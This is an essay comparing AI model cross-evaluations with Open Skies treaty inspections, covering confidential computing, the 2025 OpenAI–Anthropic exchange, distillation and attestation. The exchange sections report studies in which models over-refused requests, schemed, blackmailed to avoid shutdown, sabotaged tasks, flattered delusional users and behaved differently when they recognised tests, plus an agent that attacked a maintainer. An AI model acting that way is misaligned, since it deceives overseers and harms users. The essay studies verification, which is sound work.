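| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that avoid or restrict inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

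They call the bottom right of this table the dead zone. Satellites moved into it during the 1970s. Early military and scientific satellites looked different and did different jobs, and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. Later spacecraft could use the same docking manoeuvre to repair a satellite or to wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans found no good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspectors might have settled the matter, but they would also have seen some of the most sensitive equipment either country owned.

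Nuclear material is just as hard to classify as civilian or military, since a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States accept international inspectors at enrichment plants because the visits reveal little about their tanks, aircraft or other industries.

By these criteria, AI models belong with drones and cyberweapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, because a cluster of AI chips can train medical models one month and cyberweapons the next. The same model can also help with both jobs, and its developers sell it to banks, hospitals and armies.

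Daley places the computing used for the most advanced models somewhere in between, since a large training cluster is at least visible from outside. But to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and what they were running. The answers could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing and which buildings do secret work.

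Agreement may still be possible in the dead zone. The evidence for the zone comes from only five technologies, and many other problems between Washington and Moscow in those years may also have prevented agreement. Vaynman and Volpe also studied agreements to limit weapons, which require strong evidence that nobody is cheating. Two developers that only wanted to warn each other about dangerous capabilities could manage with weaker evidence.

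### How much access an AI evaluator needs

Evaluators' access can range from a chat window to free access to a developer's offices. Harack wrote in *AI Verification* (April 2026) that developers generally gave evaluators only "black box" access, which means sending the model questions and reading its answers. The table lists the main access levels, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Access level | Claim it can support | What it gives away |
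|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | The model can do a given task, or its safeguards fail against a given trick | Little about a model already on sale, but a good deal about an unreleased one |
| Answers with safeguards off, and the model's written reasoning | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Dangerous abilities, and text that a rival could use to train its own model |
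| The weights | The model in the test is the one the developer uses, and tests can look inside it | The whole model, if a copy gets out |
| Training data, code and records | The developer built the model as it says it did | The methods that put the developer ahead |
| Staff, sites and records of all computing | The developer has no other model or training run that it failed to declare | Future plans, security weaknesses and unrelated customers' work |

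When evaluators see only a model's answers, it is easier to prove that the model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a model may fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. Turning off the safeguards removes one possible reason for failure, which is that the model has learned to refuse.

Neither of the first two levels shows which model is answering. A developer could connect its rival's testers to a weaker version, and they would have trouble noticing. Inspectors can sometimes rule this out without seeing the weights. The developer can publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing its contents. If the tested file and the deployed file have the same fingerprint, they are the same model. Someone still has to confirm that the developer took the second fingerprint from the system that serves its customers.

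Baker and colleagues distinguish checking what a developer has declared from checking whether it has declared everything. Testing helps only with the first. To find an undeclared model, inspectors need information about the whole organisation, from interviews, whistleblowers or data centre monitoring.

A sensible agreement would therefore first identify the claim to be verified, then set the access needed to verify it. Two developers that want early warning of cyberattack abilities could begin with the first two levels of access. If they also promise not to train models above a certain size, they will need the last two levels, which developers have the most reason to refuse.

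### Separating proof from secrets

The INF sensor reported only what the treaty covered, a property Daley calls filterability. Filterability requires equipment and rules that separate proof of compliance from other secrets, and the inspected party must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to forget what they saw is not enough. Daley draws on Vaynman's idea that states want demonstrable control over the information that monitoring collects.

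Software can enforce some limits on what inspectors see. In confidential computing, an AI chip runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner and other users can't read, then releases the result with a signed statement of which program it ran. Two rivals could both read the test program in advance, run it on a private model and see only the score. Harack points out that a human inspector may remember anything in the room, but people can check that a program stores and sends only what the job requires. He describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected the code together and ran it on data that each side wanted to hide from the other.

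Harack thinks the approach is ready for commercial models, but he would not rely on today's versions to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. Manufacturers designed confidential computing for business customers, and it is probably more useful between two companies than between two governments with large intelligence services.

Even a perfectly sealed test releases a result, and a rival can combine several results to infer what the test was meant to hide. Suppose a developer keeps the size of its training run secret but will say whether it was above or below any figure its rival names. If the rival always names the midpoint of the remaining plausible range, each answer halves that range. After ten questions, the range is about a thousandth of its original width. The rival learns far less if the two sides fix one threshold in advance and allow only one question about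 each run.

Daley worries about subtler leaks. A series of routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Even a narrow report might reveal when the next model is due if it is combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. Better analysis helps inspectors find a forbidden training run, but it helps them work out secrets from the same data too. Inspectors can store the data, so a developer also has to consider what its rivals' future AI systems might infer from it.

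He expects this to become a cycle. A developer that fears what clever analysis could reveal hands over less data, which leaves its rivals less sure that it is complying. They then ask for more access, and the developer becomes more afraid. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. The argument is convincing for open-ended data such as power use and chip records, but weaker for a sealed test that returns only a yes or no, because the parties can limit in advance how much it reveals.

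Daley wants engineers to state what each mechanism can reveal beyond the compliance claim, test it against repeated questions and outside data, and limit how long anyone keeps the results. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. The work shows that leakage can be measured, at least in small cases, but he does not think it shows that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

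### An agreed resolution for AI tests

AI developers have no equivalent of the 30-centimetre rule. An equivalent would have to limit how small a difference between models a test may reveal, and both sides would have to be able to check that limit.

The number of tasks in a test could help limit how precisely inspectors can measure a model's ability, much as a camera's height limits the detail in its photographs. If a model succeeds on about half of 100 separate tasks, chance alone can easily move its score by ten percentage points in either direction. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about five points. A developer that wanted to hide small improvements could allow only a short test, or have the testers report only whether the score was above 50%. Its rivals would also want a minimum test length, much as the treaty stops a host from supplying a poor radar.

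But the score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Better tools or clearer instructions can raise that rate further. An agreed resolution would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the instructions, and the parties would have to revise it whenever someone found a better way to get results from a model.

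Calibration is harder still, because nobody has a model whose true abilities are known in advance, whereas Open Skies crews can test a camera on bars of known width. Developers could build a model with a hidden skill to see whether a test finds it, but success would not guarantee that the test works on a stronger model. A good test for cyberattack skills also doesn't measure skill with biological weapons, while a camera that resolves 30 centimetres over an airfield will do the same over a port.

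Testers and developers also have conflicting interests over who may examine the test. Under Open Skies, the host country can inspect the camera before it flies. But an AI developer that reads the test questions beforehand can train its model to pass them, and some questions are dangerous to reveal because they contain knowledge about weapons. The tester therefore has good reason to hide the questions, which are what the developer most wants to inspect. Sealed computing could protect them, but the developer would then have to accept a measurement it could not fully check.

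Even if a score were accurate, the parties would still have to decide what it meant. Baker and colleagues note that a score below an agreed threshold does not show that a model is safe unless someone has first shown that the threshold corresponds to the danger. The Open Skies negotiators had an easier job, since they could look at sample photographs to see what a resolution of 30 centimetres revealed. Two AI developers could do something similar on a small scale by choosing one danger, running the same test on several older models that both know well, and seeing which differences it reveals before using it on anything secret.

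## How one inspection is carried out

On an Open Skies flight, foreign officers photograph a country from the air while that country's officers sit beside them. Articles V to VIII of the treaty, in the Government of Canada's text, specify what each side must tell the other and when. The table shows a hypothetical flight at the shortest notice the treaty allows, assuming the crew needs four hours to get from its point of entry to the airfield where the flight starts.

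| Time | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 am | The observing party announces the flight | At least 72 hours before it arrives |
| Tuesday, 9 am | Last moment for the host to reply | Within 24 hours |
| Thursday, 9 am | The crew arrives | If it is more than 24 hours late, the host may cancel |
| Thursday, 1 pm | The crew hands over its route | At least 24 hours before take-off |
| Thursday, 5 pm | Last moment for the host to accept the route or propose changes | Within 4 hours |
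| Thursday, 9 pm | Last moment to agree on a route | Within 8 hours of the first proposal, or the crew may go home |
| Friday, 9 am | The inspection of the aircraft ends | At least 4 hours before take-off |
| Friday, 1 pm | Earliest take-off | |
| Monday, 9 am | Last moment to finish the flight | Within 96 hours of the planned arrival |

The crew must leave within 24 hours of finishing the flight, unless bad weather or a fault grounds the aircraft. The crew then has seven days to send a report to every member.

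### Before take-off

The announcement identifies the aircraft and every crew member and gives the starting airfield and the rough length of the flight, but not the route. For three days the host knows that a flight is coming but not what the inspectors want to photograph. Once it knows, it has only one day to react, which is enough time to drive a missile launcher into a shed but not to move an armoured division.

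Other rules deal with the host's worries about its visitors. Crew members come from lists of up to 400 names that governments exchange in advance. A government that suspects someone on a new list of being a spy has 30 days to object. A host doesn't normally have to receive two flights at once. The observing party announces the flight to all the other members at the same time, which makes it harder for a powerful host to privately talk a weaker neighbour out of the visit.

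The host's reply settles whose aircraft will fly. The observing party normally brings its own or borrows one from another member, but the host can insist on supplying one. The Soviet Union's condition in 1991 concerned this choice, since a foreign aircraft might carry an undeclared camera or radio receiver. Observers worry that a host's aircraft might not be good enough. It must carry the full set of sensors, which the observers inspect before the flight, and be able to cover half the planned distance without refuelling. When the observers bring the aircraft, the host inspects it.

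These inspections matter because a state has to present only one aircraft of each type for certification. If it owns four with identical sensors, other members may have tested one and taken the other three on trust. The preflight inspection covers the aircraft that will make the flight. If the host still has doubts, it can ask for a demonstration flight over the calibration target. It must then give the observers any extra time they need to complete their route, so it can't use the request to use up the 96 hours.

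A host could also try to obstruct the visit by disputing the route. It may propose changes because of the weather, a closed airfield or a breach of the treaty's planning rules, and the crew may propose alternatives. If they can't agree within eight hours, the crew can go home without using up a flight from either side's quota. The crew must then explain its decision in writing to all the members, so they will soon notice if a host does this repeatedly.

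### In the air

The host can put two flight monitors and an interpreter on the observers' aircraft, plus one more monitor for each sensor control station. On short flights in small aircraft, the observers need to accept only the two monitors and the interpreter. If the host supplies the aircraft, the observers have the right to the same number of seats. Each side can therefore watch the equipment while it is running. The pilot has sole authority over safety, and air traffic controllers must give the flight priority over ordinary traffic, so the host can't delay it while a convoy leaves the area.

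A crew could use bad weather as an excuse to fly over sites off its agreed route, so the rules restrict deviations. The crew may leave the route because of weather, cloud that blocks its cameras, technical trouble, a medical emergency or exceptional instructions from air traffic control. Everyone on board must hear about the change immediately. If the aircraft drops below a sensor's minimum height, the host can have that sensor switched off. If it strays more than 50 kilometres from the route, the host can forbid the use of all sensors.

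A flight that ends early normally counts against both quotas. But if it ended because of a faulty sensor on the host's aircraft or because one of the host's monitors fell ill, the observing party can either keep the data and count the flight, or give up the data and fly again later. This stops a host from using up a visit by supplying a bad aircraft, and it stops observers from keeping photographs from a partial flight without counting it against the quotas.

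Before the crew leaves, the host checks that the covers are back on the sensors, and both sides sign the mission report. The report records the route, the weather, when and where each sensor was running, and roughly how much data it collected. It does not interpret the photographs, so two governments that disagree about what a photograph shows can still sign the same report.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

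The closest AI equivalent so far was a cross-evaluation in June and July 2025, in which the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models. They published their findings at the same time, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first major one of its kind between laboratories.

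OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The Claude models can run with or without this step. All six models were already public, and the testers used them through an API, which lets software send questions to a model and receive its answers. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters, that would have interrupted the tests, but kept the models' own training to refuse certain requests.

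Each company used its own internal tests, so the two did not have to agree on a shared set. OpenAI says it made only minimal adjustments. The companies were looking for bad tendencies and did not try to estimate how often these would appear in ordinary use. Anthropic wanted to learn about "the most concerning actions that these models might try to take", as quoted in ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. The cooperation had limits, since Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools that August over an alleged breach of its terms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

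### What OpenAI found

OpenAI began with the instruction hierarchy, which determines which instructions a model should prioritize when they conflict. For example, a company that builds a product on the model should be able to set rules that the product's users can't override. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations in which a user pushed against the instructions, both Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because its human testers had devised the conversations to exploit weaknesses in its own models.

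The scoring in these conversations could be crude. In one, the models had instructions to speak only in poems, and the user described a friend's allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave first-aid advice, which counted as a failure, although OpenAI rightly regarded it as a success.

OpenAI tested the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into doing something its developer has forbidden. It asked each model 60 forbidden questions, disguising each question in about 20 ways for a total of roughly 1,200 prompts, and scored how well the model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but after reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people.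 The grader passed Sonnet 4 for flatly refusing but failed Opus 4 for recommending lawful criteria, such as credit history, that applied equally to everyone.

The Claude models were vulnerable to harmful requests phrased in the past tense. For example, they would describe how people had promoted racism when they should have refused to explain how to promote it. In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor and never give away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did this much better than Opus 4 with reasoning. The most effective trick was a calm message from someone posing as a fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the teaching, which fooled all but one of the models.

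The hallucination tests asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, to see whether they would invent answers. The Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On one set of short questions, both refused about a third of the history questions, while Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions and Opus 4 refused 62%. When they answered a music question, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. OpenAI's models nearly always answered, so they gave more correct answers and many more wrong ones. Which approach is better depends on whether the user prefers a guess or no answer.

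Finally, OpenAI tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions or lies about what it has done. It had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, and ran each one 100 times per model. In one scenario, the model could use a powerful tool only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini schemed noticeably more. Overall, the two companies' models differed very little, although OpenAI had developed the scenarios to catch one of its own earlier models. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of models from across the industry.

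An average over 13 scenarios doesn't show how scheming is distributed among them. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 averages 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer might be able to fix, while the second is slightly unreliable everywhere. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed.

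### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of its report, automated testers built on Claude generated thousands of interactions. Another automated investigator examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Staff also built some scenarios by hand.

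The companies' models differed most clearly on misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, and a simple request was often enough. But o3's caution also led it to wrongly refuse about 4% of requests in extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

All the models were sycophantic to some extent, flattering users or agreeing with them when the users were wrong. In the worst cases, the models at first challenged simulated users who had paranoid or other delusional beliefs, but later encouraged them. Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 and its own leading model, Opus 4, did so most often.

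All the models also attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down or replaced when a scenario gave them a strong reason and an easy opportunity. Such scenarios are artificial, but Anthropic (2026) later described a real incident. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force them to change their mind.

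Neither company wanted readers to treat the results as a ranking. OpenAI advised against sweeping conclusions, noting that it knew its own models better than Anthropic's, that access to the models differed, and that the tests were deliberately difficult. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used Claude to summarise and score much of the material, which could have introduced bias. Its tests also did not follow OpenAI's recommendations for using its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

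The scores were already dated when they came out, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that August, with improvements on several of the faults Anthropic found. A year later, Anthropic was testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### A second exchange that fell through

The companies nearly repeated the exercise in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news summary of the story, gives the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

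*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them for unknown reasons. By late September they had not repeated the exchange. Ehsan suspects that company lawyers would worry about written warnings, because if a rival reported a danger and the company released the model anyway, the report could become evidence against it in court. This guess is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the companies accepted the same risk in 2025.

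In July 2026, Elon Musk called for leading developers to review each other's models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September, OpenAI said it was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). That cooperation doesn't give any of the three companies a right to inspect the others.

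Companies don't need an agreement to test models already on sale. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A cross-evaluation of released models therefore adds only what an ordinary customer can't get, such as relaxed filters and help from the developer's staff. Access to unreleased models would add much more, but the 2026 draft left out unreleased models.

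### How the exchange compares with a flight

The largest difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other voluntarily. Either could have refused, withdrawn halfway or relaxed fewer safeguards than the other wanted. An Open Skies member can't limit a rival's flight to the parts of its territory that it has prepared for inspection.

Notice also works differently for AI. Anyone can buy access to a released model, so in principle a tester can begin with no warning. The 2025 exchange probably lost some of that surprise, since each company had to relax its filters for the other and presumably knew which accounts the testers were using. A future agreement could treat the subject of the tests as the treaty treats the route. The tester would name the model and the date several days ahead, so that the developer could arrange access, but would not reveal the subject until the tests began. Even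 the treaty's one day of warning would be too long for AI, because a developer can add a filter or change a model's instructions in minutes.

Open Skies members jointly certify their cameras, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not jointly certify their tests. Staff from both companies could have graded the same few hundred answers by hand and compared their marks with the automatic grader's. They would probably have noticed before the exchange that the grader sometimes marked a polite refusal as a failure. They could have used answers from an old model so that neither company had to reveal anything new. OpenAI also describes no equivalent of the Open Skies flight monitors, so the company under test had to rely on the tester's account of the testing.

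The treaty's rules for flights that go wrong would also have been useful. Some of Anthropic's tests depended on writing the first words of a model's answer and letting the model continue, which OpenAI's API did not let outside users do. An agreement could treat this lack of access like a faulty sensor on the host's aircraft and let the tester either accept an incomplete result or test again later with the access it needs.

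Each company wrote its own report, with its own choice of tests, examples and emphasis, and they did not agree on a joint one. The Open Skies report has the opposite weakness, because both sides sign it but it contains no findings. AI developers could combine the two approaches by signing a short record of the model versions, settings, number of attempts and any test that failed to run, and then each publishing its own interpretation. They should be able to agree on the record fairly easily, since signing it would not require either company to admit a fault.

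In some respects, the exchange revealed more than a flight can, because the testers could read the models' written reasoning, which sometimes included a plan to deceive. An aerial photograph of a barracks gives no comparable evidence of what its commander intends. Such plans were easier to spot in o3, which tended to write explicitly about lying, than in Opus 4, which often did much the same thing without using such words.

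The exchange also gave each company tests it might not have thought of. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that in-house testers tend to focus on the kinds of harm their company has already defined. Anthropic's tests included whistleblowing and what it called bizarre behaviour. OpenAI had not treated these as priorities but said it found the tests valuable. Anthropic made a similar argument for comparing notes, writing that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone" (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). It also published its testing materials so that others could rerun the tests, whereas a past inspection flight cannot be repeated.

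### What a good result shows

A clear photograph of an empty airfield is strong evidence that the airfield was empty at that moment, but a good test result for an AI model is weaker evidence, partly because of chance. A model that schemes in 3% of runs of a scenario still has about a 5% chance of never scheming in 100 runs (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A 3% rate could be serious for a model that carries out the same task thousands of times a day.

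A model can also pass because it doesn't understand the test. OpenAI found that the Claude models sometimes resisted jailbreaks translated into Guarani, a South American language, seemingly because they could not understand the request. A later model with better Guarani might therefore be less safe.

Testers also vary in their skill at drawing out what a model can do, and they usually know their own models best. OpenAI's models, for example, accept a message from the software developer as well as the usual system message. Claude had no such feature, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison in its tutoring test. When OpenAI restored the message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 improved to above 0.75. A rival that didn't know about the feature would have made these models look easier to manipulate than they were in real products.

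In a test of dangerous abilities, the same inexperience makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic tested whether models could sabotage a task without being caught. The Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at carrying out long tasks. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found that o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage. Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up may also have held back OpenAI's reasoning models, so o4-mini's true ability may have been higher still. A developer that wants reassurance about a rival's model should therefore ask the rival's engineers to help get the best performance out of it, although they have an incentive not to try hard.

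The hardest problem is that models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently because of it. OpenAI saw signs of this in both companies' models in 2025. It gave o3 a programming task with a speed requirement it could not meet securely, and o3 reasoned that the task was probably a trap and that it must not cheat. Opus 4 suspected that the scenario with the supervisor's promise was a test of its decisions under pressure. These runs alone don't show what either model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

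By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of tests of their behaviour, according to OpenAI. Part of the cause may be the way people write tests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. They suggest also studying how models behave in real conversations. This would suit rival developers, who could use public collections of conversations without asking each other for private customer data.

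Test results could be misleading if a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it detects 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of all tests. If its successor detects 95%, that rate will fall to 0.5%, and the developer could honestly report that misconduct in tests had fallen by three quarters, even though the successor is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

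This makes some encouraging findings hard to interpret. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers in scenarios that gave them a chance to commit blackmail, espionage or murder. Some instructions told the models that someone was monitoring them, and others that nobody was. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, behaved much better than earlier ones. But the discussion of the study notes that the latest Claude and GPT models seem extremely good at telling a test from real use, and that a more realistic set-up would be worth trying. Better training and better recognition of tests could each explain the improvement, and the difference matters a great deal to a rival relying on the result.

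An AI model may behave better under inspection than it does at work, even if its developer never ordered it to. The developer could open the model to its rival in good faith, pass every test and be as badly misled as the rival. Aerial photography doesn't have this problem, because a tank looks the same whether or not anyone is photographing it. A host government can still hide the tank once it learns the route, but it knows what it is hiding because it gave the order.

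## What changes because a model can be copied

Inspecting an AI model raises two problems that the Open Skies negotiators did not face with tanks. First, anyone who reads the whole weights file can keep a working copy, whereas photographing a tank does not give the observer a tank. Developers therefore have to worry that inspectors will leave with their model. Second, the same file can run in a hundred buildings at once, whereas a tank can only be in one place. An inspector who examines the file in one building learns nothing about the other 99, so inspectors have to worry that the model they tested isn't the one in use.

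### What an inspector could take away

If a developer hands its weights file to a rival for testing, the rival gets everything the developer paid for in training. Even an honest rival could have the file stolen, so the developer would also be relying on its competitor's security. Getting the file back wouldn't protect the developer, because someone could have kept a copy.

A model's answers alone reveal less, but still a good deal. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

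Developers can also distill a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba another 151 million exchanges that took place between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day.

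Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with these companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China. But the NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six companies and inferred from the scale of the distillation that it was the core of those companies' strategy. The number of exchanges isn't enough to support that conclusion, because it doesn't measure how much the answers improved the models. Some details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, months after R1 came out. The evidence that Chinese companies collected answers on a huge scale is still much stronger than the evidence about what they gained.

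An inspection needs far fewer answers than distillation does. In the 2025 exchange with OpenAI, Anthropic's automated investigator used only about 5,000 turns per model, roughly a thirtieth of the number in even the DeepSeek campaign. A cap on questions could therefore allow a serious test without providing enough answers for distillation.

However, each answer from an inspection could be more useful to a distiller, because inspectors may see an unreleased model with its filters relaxed and its full reasoning visible. Distillers particularly want the reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts, for example, asked Claude to write out the steps behind a finished answer. Testers also want the reasoning, because a model's plan to deceive may appear only there.

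### What the safeguards cost the evaluator

The simplest safeguard is to keep the model on its owner's machines and let the rival send questions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. This protects the weights, but it lets the owner decide what testers can do. To make distillation harder, Anthropic has stopped users of its newest models from editing the messages or instructions around a model's recorded reasoning partway through a conversation. Anthropic says such edits have legitimate uses, which it still supports in other ways. For example, a tester might change one earlier message to see whether the model would still have lied.

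These defences seem to work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. But a rival's safety tests can look like distillation, since both can involve thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and a developer that followed this advice could unintentionally spoil a rival's test. An inspection agreement would have to exempt the testers' accounts, so the developer would know exactly which prompts were part of the test.

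Inspectors who need access to the weights could work in a secure room with no outside connection, where they are searched at the door. They would have to leave most of their colleagues and tools outside and rely on whatever chips the owner provided. This setup might be enough to ask the model a few hundred questions, but examining its internals can take a lot of computing power and repeated attempts.

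Query limits make rare faults harder to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 answers. A test of 5,000 questions would miss it about 61% of the time, while one of 30,000 would miss it about 5% of the time. The larger test is well below the size of the DeepSeek campaign, so a cap of a few tens of thousands of questions seems a reasonable starting point for a model that is already public.

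The parties could also destroy the test records, as OpenAI and Anthropic planned in their abandoned 2026 agreement. Stored conversations need protection because developers can train on them without using the original model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes conversations bought from third parties as harder to stop than direct attacks. But a tester that destroys its records can't recheck a surprising result or defend it if the developer denies it, and the developer can't be sure that every record is gone. It might be better for the developer to keep the transcripts and the tester to keep a digital fingerprint of them, which would reveal any later change.

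### How a developer could mislead its inspectors

A developer could show inspectors one version of a model and use another, keep undeclared copies, or alter the model after the test. None of this requires a secret factory, and altering the model may not be dishonest, since developers update their models all the time.

Customers who buy access to AI models already have this problem. Many companies sell access to models that others developed and released, and a seller can save money by secretly running a smaller or compressed version. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the original weights. Some of those sellers may have made honest mistakes. A fault in Anthropic's own service made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went undetected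 for weeks.

Testers can sometimes tell from answers alone that a seller has substituted another model for the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that calculates how likely the advertised model would have been to write each answer. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from real services. When a seller used a substitute for 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

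The method is useful for customers but not much help to rival developers. It worked because the researchers had the advertised models' public weights and could calculate what those models would have written. An inspector has no such reference for a rival's secret model. Ordinary safety tests are no substitute because, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out, they can expose faults in a model but can't confirm that it is the expected checkpoint.

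### Fingerprints and signed statements

Publishing a fingerprint of the weights file is the first step towards proving which model is in use. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program called a hash function calculates from the file. Changing even one weight gives a completely different string.

A fingerprint can't show how much two files differ. A harmless compressed version of a model fails to match the original, and so does a version retrained to help with cyberattacks. The parties would need to record each permitted change or test the model again after every one. A rival also has no reason to trust the developer's claim that the fingerprint came from the file that is running.

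Attestation is meant to settle that. It uses statements that chips produce in confidential computing and sign with a secret key. The manufacturer builds the key into the chip, and the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read it, so an inspector who checks the signature knows that the statement came from a genuine chip.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that links a test to later use of the same model:

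1. The tester and the developer send the test and the weights, both encrypted, into a protected area that neither can read.
2. The machine runs the test and publishes the score, along with signed fingerprints of the model and the test.
3. When the developer puts the model into service, a protected machine checks its fingerprint against the published one and refuses to start if they differ.
4. Each user receives a signed statement linking the answer to the tested model and its score.

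They ran a small Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The system worked but was slow, producing fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on the ordinary chip. The model also had to be compressed to fit, which helps explain why its score on a general knowledge test was 51%, down from 59%.

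Newer chips have removed much of that slowdown. Schnabl and colleagues used ordinary processors because the protected AI chips of the time could not work together on a large model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the links between several AI chips and let an outsider check the whole system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one.

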